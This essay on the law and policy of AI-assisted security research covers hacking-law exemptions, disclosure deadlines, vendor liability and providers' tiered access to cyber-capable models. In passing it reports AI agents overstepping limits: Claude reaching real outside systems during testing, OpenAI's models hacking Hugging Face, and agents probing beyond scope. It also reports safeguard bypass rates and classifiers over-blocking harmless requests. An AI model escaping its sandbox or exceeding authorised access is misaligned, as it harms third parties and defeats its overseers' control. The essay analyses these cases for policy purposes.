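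Written instructions are a weak way to keep an agent within scope. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* describes three occasions when Claude entered outside organisations' systems. Techdirt explains that some of the prompts described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the model connected to real systems. When it found a way out, it treated this as part of the exercise. The researcher would do better to put the storage device on a separate network that blocks every other address. This prevents the harm, and the configuration file is good evidence of the researcher's intent.

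Researchers who had no criminal intent may still have to pay for damage their AI agents cause. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. If a researcher's agent accidentally entered a hospital's systems and caused them to fail, the hospital might sue for negligence. Its best argument would be that the researcher had not used a firewall to contain the agent.

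### Proportionality and scale

Researchers usually have to stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. If a vendor's server lets anyone open any customer's files by changing a number in a web address, a researcher can prove it without opening a stranger's files, by buying a second device and opening its files from the first device's account. An AI agent told to "determine the full impact" might instead try every number up to a million, opening other customers' files.

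Automated data collection caused legal trouble long before AI agents existed. In 2010 two men used a script to guess identification numbers on an AT&T website and collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses. A court sentenced one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, to 41 months in prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether the script's access was unauthorised.

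An AI agent that sends requests too quickly can create legal risk even if it reads no data. Article 4 of the European Union's 2013 directive covers seriously hindering a system by, among other things, transmitting data to it, if the person acts intentionally and without right. A researcher who overloads a server by accident lacks that intent. But if the vendor complains that the server has slowed down and the researcher leaves the agent running, the overload no longer looks accidental. Limiting requests per minute avoids most of this risk, though testing takes longer.

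Proportionality is harder to apply when many researchers test at once. If two hundred people point similar agents at the same popular device's servers on the day a new model comes out, each test may be modest, but together they may bring the service down. The Belgian and Portuguese conditions apply to what each researcher did, and no researcher can see the combined effect.

### Data that leaves the researcher's computer

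A human tester who opens a stranger's file by mistake can close it and report what happened. But if an agent that runs on a cloud AI model opens the file, it may already have sent the contents to the AI provider. The researcher may not be able to delete that copy and may not know how long the provider keeps it.

In Portugal, researchers who send data to an AI provider could lose the exemption, which requires them to maintain confidentiality, handle personal data lawfully and delete the data within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. A contract requiring the provider to delete the data promptly would help. It would be safer to run an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer, though that model may be weaker, or to use only test accounts that contain no real people's data.

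The agent also sends the provider details of the flaw. Belgium forbids public disclosure without the CSIRT's consent, but a private exchange with a model probably doesn't count as public. Vendors' terms can be stricter. Under the 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty rules, researchers may not disclose a flaw to any third party without the company's written permission. Read literally, this would forbid researchers from using a competitor's cloud model to analyse a flaw in Anthropic's systems. The company may not have intended this, but a researcher who used one would be relying on its goodwill.

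### Reporting hundreds of flaws promptly

Belgium's deadlines suit someone who finds one flaw. If an agent flags 60 possible flaws in 20 organisations' systems overnight, the researcher may have to send the short notices the next day, before knowing which flaws are real. This is because the deadlines run from the discovery of a *potential* vulnerability. Sending the notices in time is possible, since each only needs to identify the system and describe the problem simply. Checking all 60 flaws and writing full reports within 72 hours would be hard for one person. If the researcher sends the reports without checking the flaws, the recipients have to do it, and that burden drove the maintainers of curl to stop paying for reports.

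The simplest answer is for researchers to search for vulnerabilities no faster than they can report them. This gives up part of AI's advantage, but an agent that searches for an hour and then waits for its user to check the results is still faster than most people working alone.

Even a large company struggles with the volume. Anthropic (2026) uses outside security firms to check its models' findings in open-source software before people report them to the maintainers. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. (It needs no exemption from hacking law for this, because anyone may download open-source code and search the copy.)

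Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for others. For flaws that attackers already use, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of seven days, which can be extended by seven more. A short period makes sense if attackers can find the same flaw with a similar model, but the patch figures suggest that many maintainers will miss the deadline. A researcher who relies on the Belgian exemption cannot set such a deadline alone, because the national CSIRT must agree to publication.

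Researchers who find a flaw in a shared component have to report it to many recipients. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that one form had 7 fields and another 53, and that only three systems let people report anonymously. It proposes a single form that can send a standard report to several recipients. Under NIS2, software researchers in the EU can already get help from a coordinator when a flaw affects many vendors, though the directive's drafters did not plan for AI agents that search for flaws overnight.

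### Permission by contract

A vendor can remove much of the legal risk to researchers by inviting their work. Authorised access is not access "without right", so a clear invitation protects researchers more than a promise not to sue. Many companies publish both an invitation and a promise through bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne, which offers standard safe harbor wording. HackerOne's separate safe harbor for AI research covers people who test AI systems, not people who use AI to test ordinary software.

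Anthropic's May 2026 rules are typical in letting the company decide which researchers are protected. Researchers must test only to find and report flaws, exploit a flaw no more than they need to prove it, and avoid other people's data. If they access such data by accident, they must tell the company and keep none of it. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

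The rules do not ban AI agents, but researchers must validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration, and the company may close false or theoretical reports written by AI. Researchers must also label their traffic with their HackerOne name. This is particularly useful for AI-assisted research because a security team that sees thousands of rapid requests can tell whose agent is sending them and ask that researcher to stop it.

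These promises bind only the company that makes them. They don't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and they cannot authorise access to another company's systems. The vendors that most need outside testing may also be the least likely to make such promises.

The researcher may also have a contract with the AI provider. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview worked under terms that limited how they shared their findings. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic later let them share information with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Without that change, a user could have had to breach the contract to send the notices that Belgian law requires within 24 hours.

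### Cathedral and Anthropic

These contractual questions came up in a dispute in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents used flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic runs for sales, personnel and IT work, and did not attack Claude. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

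Cathedral presented the result as a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, adds that Cathedral reported the result to Anthropic through the testing programme and also notified the suppliers of the flawed software, which it has not named publicly.

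Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, along with some business contact details and basic user account records, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the company's claim that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

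If the May rules still applied in October, Cathedral would have the most trouble defending how much data the agents reached. One harmless record would have proved that the agents could get in, but they reached several kinds of sensitive information. Cathedral could reply that an agent has to open a file to learn what is in it, and that a list of the exposed systems helped Anthropic judge the danger. The agents' complete logs would show what they opened after the first entry, but neither company has published them.

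It is also debatable whether Cathedral's contacts with others followed the rules. Under those rules, researchers may not tell third parties about a flaw without written confirmation, but they may report similar flaws to other organisations. Notifying the suppliers fits the second rule well, and the suppliers could hardly have repaired their software otherwise. The draft report that the *Washington Post* reviewed is harder to fit under either rule without knowing what Anthropic had agreed to.

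Anthropic's permission may not have been enough in any case. An agent looking for the easiest way in has no reason to notice that the next system belongs to someone else. If a supplier ran the flawed software on its own servers, the agents also entered that supplier's computers, which only the supplier could authorise. The public accounts leave out where the software ran.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers' software better. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, since a test can break the rules and still find something important. But under the May rules, the company whose weakness Cathedral exposed also judges whether Cathedral acted in good faith.

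A statute like Belgium's or Portugal's would let a court decide instead, but Cathedral might not get a better result. Under the Belgian test, it would have to show that each kind of data was necessary to verify or report the flaw. Under the Portuguese test, a prosecutor could ask whether publicity for a company that sells security tools and has a $1.4 billion valuation from investors is a financial benefit beyond normal pay.

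### Whether vendor liability should come with a safe harbor for researchers

Liability makes an outside report more dangerous to the vendor. Once a researcher reports a flaw, such as a missing login check, the vendor can no longer claim it didn't know, and a customer who suffers an attack can use the report as evidence. The vendor may respond by repairing the flaw or by threatening to sue the researcher. Where hacking law has no exemption for researchers, that threat is easy to make and credible. The best reason to link liability reform with legal protection for researchers is that making vendors liable for flaws also gives them a stronger motive to silence the people who find them.

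Outside reports also give a vendor less reason to avoid looking for flaws, because it cannot control a dated report held by a researcher and a national CSIRT. If many researchers can test products lawfully, a vendor that avoids searching will often end up with records of the flaws anyway, without the benefit of having found them first.

The main objection to legal protection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. AI makes this more serious, because a hostile agent and a helpful one may send the same requests for hours. Belgium's deadlines partly address the problem, because an intruder who has told nobody after 24 hours cannot use the exemption. A criminal who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to file a notice, but one who expects to be caught might do so as insurance. Requiring researchers to label their traffic and register before testing a live service would make this abuse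 harder, but would cause some delay and loss of anonymity.

A broader exemption would also place burdens on people who have not agreed to them. Security teams would have to investigate more harmless intrusions, maintainers would receive more reports, and more AI agents run by strangers could access customers' private files. When researchers test copies they own, only the extra reports remain a burden. Legislators could therefore protect that kind of testing broadly, including from copyright claims and licence terms, and set stricter conditions for testing live services.

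*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbors that apply only to people who follow established best practices, and that avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. The paper is about outside audits of AI companies, but its recommendation also applies to software testing. For AI-assisted research, a statute could rule out prosecution and lawsuits over the access itself while leaving researchers liable for damage they cause through carelessness, such as by running an agent with no network limits. This would protect researchers less than the full civil exemption that NIS2 encourages, and they would need insurance, which a student or a volunteer may not be able to afford.

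If the US Congress ever gives vendors a safe harbor from liability for developing software securely, it could require them in return to authorise good-faith research on their products. This would not require any change to the CFAA, which already allows authorised access. The permission would not cover vendors that chose not to join the scheme, or suppliers whose systems an AI agent might reach through a participating vendor.

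## How AI companies decide who may use their strongest models for finding flaws

A researcher who has the vendor's permission to test a device still needs an AI model that will do the work, and AI providers largely choose their own customers. A provider can keep a dangerous model from the public. It can also sell the model to everyone but add classifiers, which are programs that block requests that look like hacking. It can then relax the classifiers for customers it has checked.

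Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave that model and later Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models reached the public or attackers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to hinder defenders, and that as far as it knew, no AI developer had built such safeguards.

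OpenAI took a different approach that month, concentrating less on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its Cyber Verification Program had offered one level of access to less powerful models. In October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers that all include Mythos. Glasswing members move to the highest tier and keep their current models without a new review.

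### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes the tiers as of early December. A red team is a group that plays the attacker, and a penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
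| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests and writing exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Main checks | Identity, the nature of the work, account security | Evidence of testing experience, background checks, stricter security | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
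| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In every tier Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference.

People outside the programme can still use the generally available models to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the classifiers may interrupt them when they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works. The classifiers also block some harmless requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to point out interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a tool that programmers use to track changes. Claude Code blocked the request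 and linked to the verification form. This happened in April, soon after Anthropic introduced the classifiers, but the company still warns that even approved users will have some requests wrongly blocked.

The storage vendor from the earlier examples should be able to get Defense Access to check its own product. It would have to supply its legal name, address and registration number, and meet account security rules. To write exploits, it would need Red Team Access. For that, an in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small vendor may be unable to meet these requirements. It could hire a testing firm, but the firm would need its own access tier and a separate approval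 to work for clients.

The two-day target also affects the vendor's liability. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a vendor might try to excuse an undiscovered flaw by arguing that it could not get access to the model able to find it. That will be difficult to argue about Mythos 5.2 unless the vendor can show that Anthropic turned it down, because any business that passes the Defense Access checks can use the model.

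The researcher in Brussels can apply only for Defense Access, which requires a passport or similar document and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work and coordinated disclosure as internal use, so the researcher needs no second approval. Defense Access covers confirming a flaw but not developing an exploit. That limit is unclear for memory errors, because researchers usually confirm them by building at least part of an exploit.

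Anthropic also keeps participants' data to check for misuse and exempts only some organisations. This could conflict with Portugal's exemption for researchers, which sets a deadline for deleting data.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. Customers without approval can use the ordinary models for secure code review, threat modelling and patching, under standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

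Individuals can apply only for Blue, which does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. The researcher in Brussels would get fewer refusals only on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic gives an approved individual its strongest model and limits the tasks, whereas OpenAI limits both the model and the tasks. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed safeguards for the original Astra to Blue users.

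An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. Organisations describe their security work and abilities. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one, and states that the checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which may favour a well-known security firm over a student. A large contract does not guarantee access.

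OpenAI lets users test only systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test. This is stricter than Belgian law, which can protect a researcher who probes a vendor's server without asking. The researcher could argue that the statute authorises the test, but OpenAI's wording suggests that permission must come from the owner. A researcher could therefore lose access for a test that is legal in Belgium.

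### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has been the most selective. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, open only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had not published its selection criteria.

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the intended partners as governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and telecoms networks, and companies whose technology underlies many other products. More than 650 partners had joined by that date. They get the successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes and tests the repairs.

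According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share it. They may use it for reverse engineering and simulated attacks, but only for defence or academic research.

A vendor of home storage devices is not an obvious priority for Google, and a lone researcher fits none of the listed groups. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models, so the storage vendor could still automate finding and fixing flaws, but without the specialised model.

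### What a refused applicant can do

Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days and recommends including stronger evidence. It describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. It publishes general reasons for refusals, including an organisation's main business, doubts about its identity, and the risk that someone could pass the capabilities on or force the organisation to hand over access. Because of that last risk, a storage vendor with excellent engineers might still be refused if its government can compel companies to share technology. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

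OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says some applicants may get another attempt at verification, but if an account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI's Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Approved users can contact support about a wrongly blocked request. Google asks applicants to go through their Google Cloud account team and promises to respond to partners that meet its criteria.

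After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes what may be the same problem. Access that had worked the day before disappeared on 19 August, and the website then showed the account as ineligible. Someone halfway through checking a flaw would have had to stop or switch to another model.

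Someone in the EU who is refused access might have an argument under data protection law, which gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing access to a tool might qualify if the person needs it for paid work, but probably not if they use it for a hobby.

### The AI provider's duties in the EU

An AI provider has to worry about what customers do with its model and what the model does by itself, while a storage vendor is liable for flaws in its own product.

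The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, require safeguards, or tell the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

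The Act does not require providers to run access programmes. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, lists staged access to a model as an example of a safeguard, so a provider that verifies its users can point to the code if the Commission questions a release. The Commission's enforcement powers all concern risks from a model, and none lets it penalise a provider for turning away an honest researcher. Refusing an ambiguous request is therefore safer for the provider.

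The Product Liability Directive adds a more remote risk, because it treats software, including AI models, as a product. If an attacker used a model to wipe a family's disks, the family could try to claim that the model was defective because it lacked a safeguard. They would have to identify the model, show that the public was entitled to expect it to refuse, and prove that a refusal would have prevented the loss. The last point would be very hard to prove if the attacker could have done the same with an open-weight model.

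### From state laws to a refused request

California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws apply to large developers, which in New York means those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The developers must publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. Some states also require audits.

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined these laws and six pending bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. None of them regulates researchers or creates a new offence for them. Disclose.io argues that they could still make a researcher's request more likely to fail:

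1. The law requires the developer to write down how it will manage catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks.
2. The risks that count are enormous. The four enacted laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no authorised test of a storage device would approach.
3. The developer cannot wait until an attack reaches the threshold, so its compliance work covers any capability that could in theory lead to one.
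4. A request for help with an exploit involves that capability. The developer now has one more reason to refuse if the request is ambiguous, and most of the laws give it no reason to ask first whether the user has permission.

Disclose.io calls this an inference, not something the laws require. AI companies were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills. It thinks the laws give companies a legal justification for their existing filters and bring those filters to the attention of their boards.

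The inference is plausible, but showing that a law caused any particular refusal would take evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic opened Mythos to many more people in October, after all four states had acted, which suggests that legal duties need not lead to more refusals. A developer can also manage the risk by checking who its users are, and can describe those checks in its safety framework.

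The wording of the laws matters most for AI agents that work alone. All four laws cover a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a person did it. A test that a person directs step by step is clearly outside this description. But if the storage vendor tells an agent to attack the vendor's own test server overnight with nobody supervising, only the very high damage threshold keeps the test out of the risks that the developer must plan for. A pending bill in Michigan is broader than these laws and would count any attack that a model "assisted".

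Connecticut's law avoids this problem, as Disclose.io notes, by making permission part of its definition of a cyberattack. The law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds the permission given, and that damages data or a system or makes either unavailable. The vendor authorised the overnight test, so it is not a cyberattack in Connecticut, however little supervision the agent had. If the agent strayed from the test server into a hospital's network and disabled it, that would still be a cyberattack. Merely copying the hospital's files would not seem to meet the definition, because the files would remain intact and available, though the law's reference to theft might apply.

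Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other legislators but notes that it is not a safe harbor. Under the definition, an AI developer need not plan for authorised tests as a catastrophic risk, but it can still refuse to help with them. The developer also cannot reliably tell from a prompt whether the user has permission, so Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test. A lone researcher with a lawful copy of a device may find authorisation harder to document.

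### Lawsuits and bills against AI providers

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

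Verifying customers would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were OpenAI's own. The case still matters for access programmes. If a court accepts the argument that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, the victim of an attack by a customer might argue the same about the provider. The provider could use its approval file to show that it checked the customer's identity and purpose, but the victim could use the same file to show that the provider knew the customer's line of work and chose to relax the safeguards. A vendor's list of unfixed flaws could similarly be used as evidence for or against it.

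The two Senate proposals, the AI LEAD Act and Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents, would make this exposure more definite. Under these bills, if a penetration tester's agent escaped and damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital might have claims against both the tester and the AI provider. The hospital would probably pursue the provider, which has more money.

A provider in that position might demand that approved users carry insurance or promise to cover its losses. A large testing firm could agree to this, but few independent researchers could. The effect would depend on the law's final wording. If a provider could avoid liability by verifying its users carefully, it would have a reason to keep admitting them.

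### The European blueprint for access

In its July action plan, the European Commission complained that private and often non-European companies decide who gets AI with advanced cyber capabilities. It accepted that safety may justify restrictions but said providers often do not make their criteria or selection process clear. European authorities and infrastructure operators might therefore get the tools too late.

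The Commission and ENISA are to write a "European Blueprint for structured access". It should set criteria for different kinds of organisations, including public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and explain how to identify them. It should also set security conditions and create a mechanism to make access easier for those that qualify. Providers would be encouraged to tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

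The blueprint will be guidance and will not impose new obligations on providers. Anthropic could still refuse a French grid operator that met every criterion, and the blueprint would give the operator no right to challenge the refusal. The Commission may still influence whom providers admit, because it also enforces the AI Act. If it declares a set of checks adequate, a provider that uses them can admit European customers with less fear of a fine.

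The plan also calls for measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access to a model. Anthropic, for example, reviews each applicant for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government, so a European organisation that tests power grids for weaknesses would have to pass a review involving a foreign government. The Commission will also consider joint purchasing with member states.

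The European Commission promised the blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, so it has until the end of the year. The blueprint had apparently not appeared by early December. The Commission's web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, updated on 24 November, still describes it as future work.

### The US request on cryptography research

Governments can also put pressure on AI providers without a law. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying for the US and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The NSA had made the request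 weeks earlier, and by 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed it.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the matter to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models, and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, an intelligence agency is already influencing which models reach customers.

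OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not announce a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unreleased models found the flaws, that the companies will not publish their methods, and that they will move their own systems to other encryption by mid-2027. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, so honest cryptographers may have more requests refused.

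A provider can challenge an AI Act fine in court, and anyone can read the state laws. But when a government makes a request privately, outsiders have nothing to challenge. If a model refuses a researcher's question, the researcher will not know whether the refusal came from the provider's own policy or a government's wishes. Secrecy may still be reasonable here, since publishing a way to weaken common encryption would help attackers long before most companies could replace that encryption.

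The secrecy could also affect vendors' liability. Suppose the storage device relies on an encryption method that one of the unreleased models can weaken. An attacker later discovers the same weakness and uses it to corrupt a family's files. The vendor could argue that nobody outside the AI companies could have known about the weakness, because those companies kept their methods secret. But the NSA has publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption, and a court might decide that a vendor who ignored the warning already knew enough about the risk.

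## Whether vendor liability strengthens the case for restricting access

An AI provider that gives a new model to vendors first hopes they will fix their products before attackers have an equally good tool. Liability gives those vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly. It also makes vendors without early access pay for flaws the model could have found, so both supporters and opponents of restricting access can cite liability in their favor.

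### The case for a head start

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's argument for restricting access. Anthropic expected other developers to match Claude Mythos Preview before long, so it gave the model first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities that can also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

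Mozilla's 423 Firefox fixes in April 2026 suggest that a vendor can fix many bugs in a few months. Mozilla had made only about 420 fixes in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Extra time may also help defenders more than attackers at the moment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely. A criminal can run an agent against a hundred companies and ignore its mistakes, while a company that lets an agent change its own systems has to deal with any damage the agent causes.

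Liability matters because many vendors are less diligent than Mozilla. A storage company with early access and no liability could read the model's findings and postpone the repairs until after its next product launch. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, that delay can be expensive. The release of a capable open-weight model would probably make attacks more likely, so each repair would save the vendor more in expected liability, and the vendor gains most by finishing repairs before the release. CERT-EU expects the Cyber Resilience Act to give vendors another reason to invest in security while AI is making flaws cheaper to find.

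A head start protects customers only if vendors use it, and liability makes that more likely. Nobody has been able to test this yet, because the Directive is only now taking effect and Mozilla made its April repairs without pressure from the Directive.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that restriction is unfair to vendors. A vendor without access to the model may owe compensation for the kind of flaw that only a competitor with access had a good chance of removing in time. Strict liability often has harsh results, but this one is harder to defend because an AI provider's choice of customers determines which vendor pays.

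The early programmes were also small. CERT-EU counted twelve launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and more than 40 other organisations. Companies and officials who spoke to ENISA warned that small and medium-sized businesses might need help to get the latest models. Restricted access can still protect outsiders, because when a partner fixes a shared library, the fix reaches every product that uses it. That covers the storage device's preview code, but nobody else will fix a login page that the vendor wrote itself.

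When access is restricted, volunteer maintainers and independent researchers lose the months in which their findings would be most useful. Families whose disks were wiped may also be worse off, because they have to prove that the device was defective. If the vendor can search the software with a powerful model and the family's expert can't, fewer claims will succeed, and the vendor will have less reason to use its head start. A vendor might favour restriction because it slows down claimants as well as attackers.

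This last effect is probably small, because lawsuits are slow. A family attacked in June 2028 might not need expert evidence until 2029, and by then an open-weight model will probably be as good as the restricted model of 2028. The researcher in Brussels cannot wait that long, because people may lose their files before the flaw is found.

Others think restriction won't last long enough to matter. In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects guardrails at the large AI companies to gain "a few months at best", because models that people run on their own computers won't have them. Schneier also doesn't think developers can build a model that only defends, just as a medical school can't teach doctors to treat poisoning without teaching them how poisons work. The Risky Business newsletter's *Open Weight Model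 Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went further in June, interpreting a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that governments no longer expected to keep these abilities away from criminals.

But a few months is roughly what supporters of restriction are asking for. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn wrote in September that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time, and urged the industry to use the strongest models to fix as much as possible while it still could. Jyn noted that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage people from using open models, but thought the company was right about this. Jyn considers getting the fixes to users the hard part.

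Two people quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* disagree about the same problem. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face defends openness, while Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, replies that attackers adapt faster than hospitals. Both can be right, since an open model helps a hospital find its weaknesses but does not help it replace an old scanner that runs on outdated software any sooner.

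### How far behind open-weight models are

How long the head start lasts depends on how soon anyone can download a comparable model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October 2026. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other measures give shorter gaps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which was new in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it trailed both on a test of building exploits. Z.ai trained the model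 specifically to find vulnerabilities and published the scores itself, so they may overstate its ability. If the pattern is real, closed models have their shortest lead in finding flaws, the ability that vendors need most.

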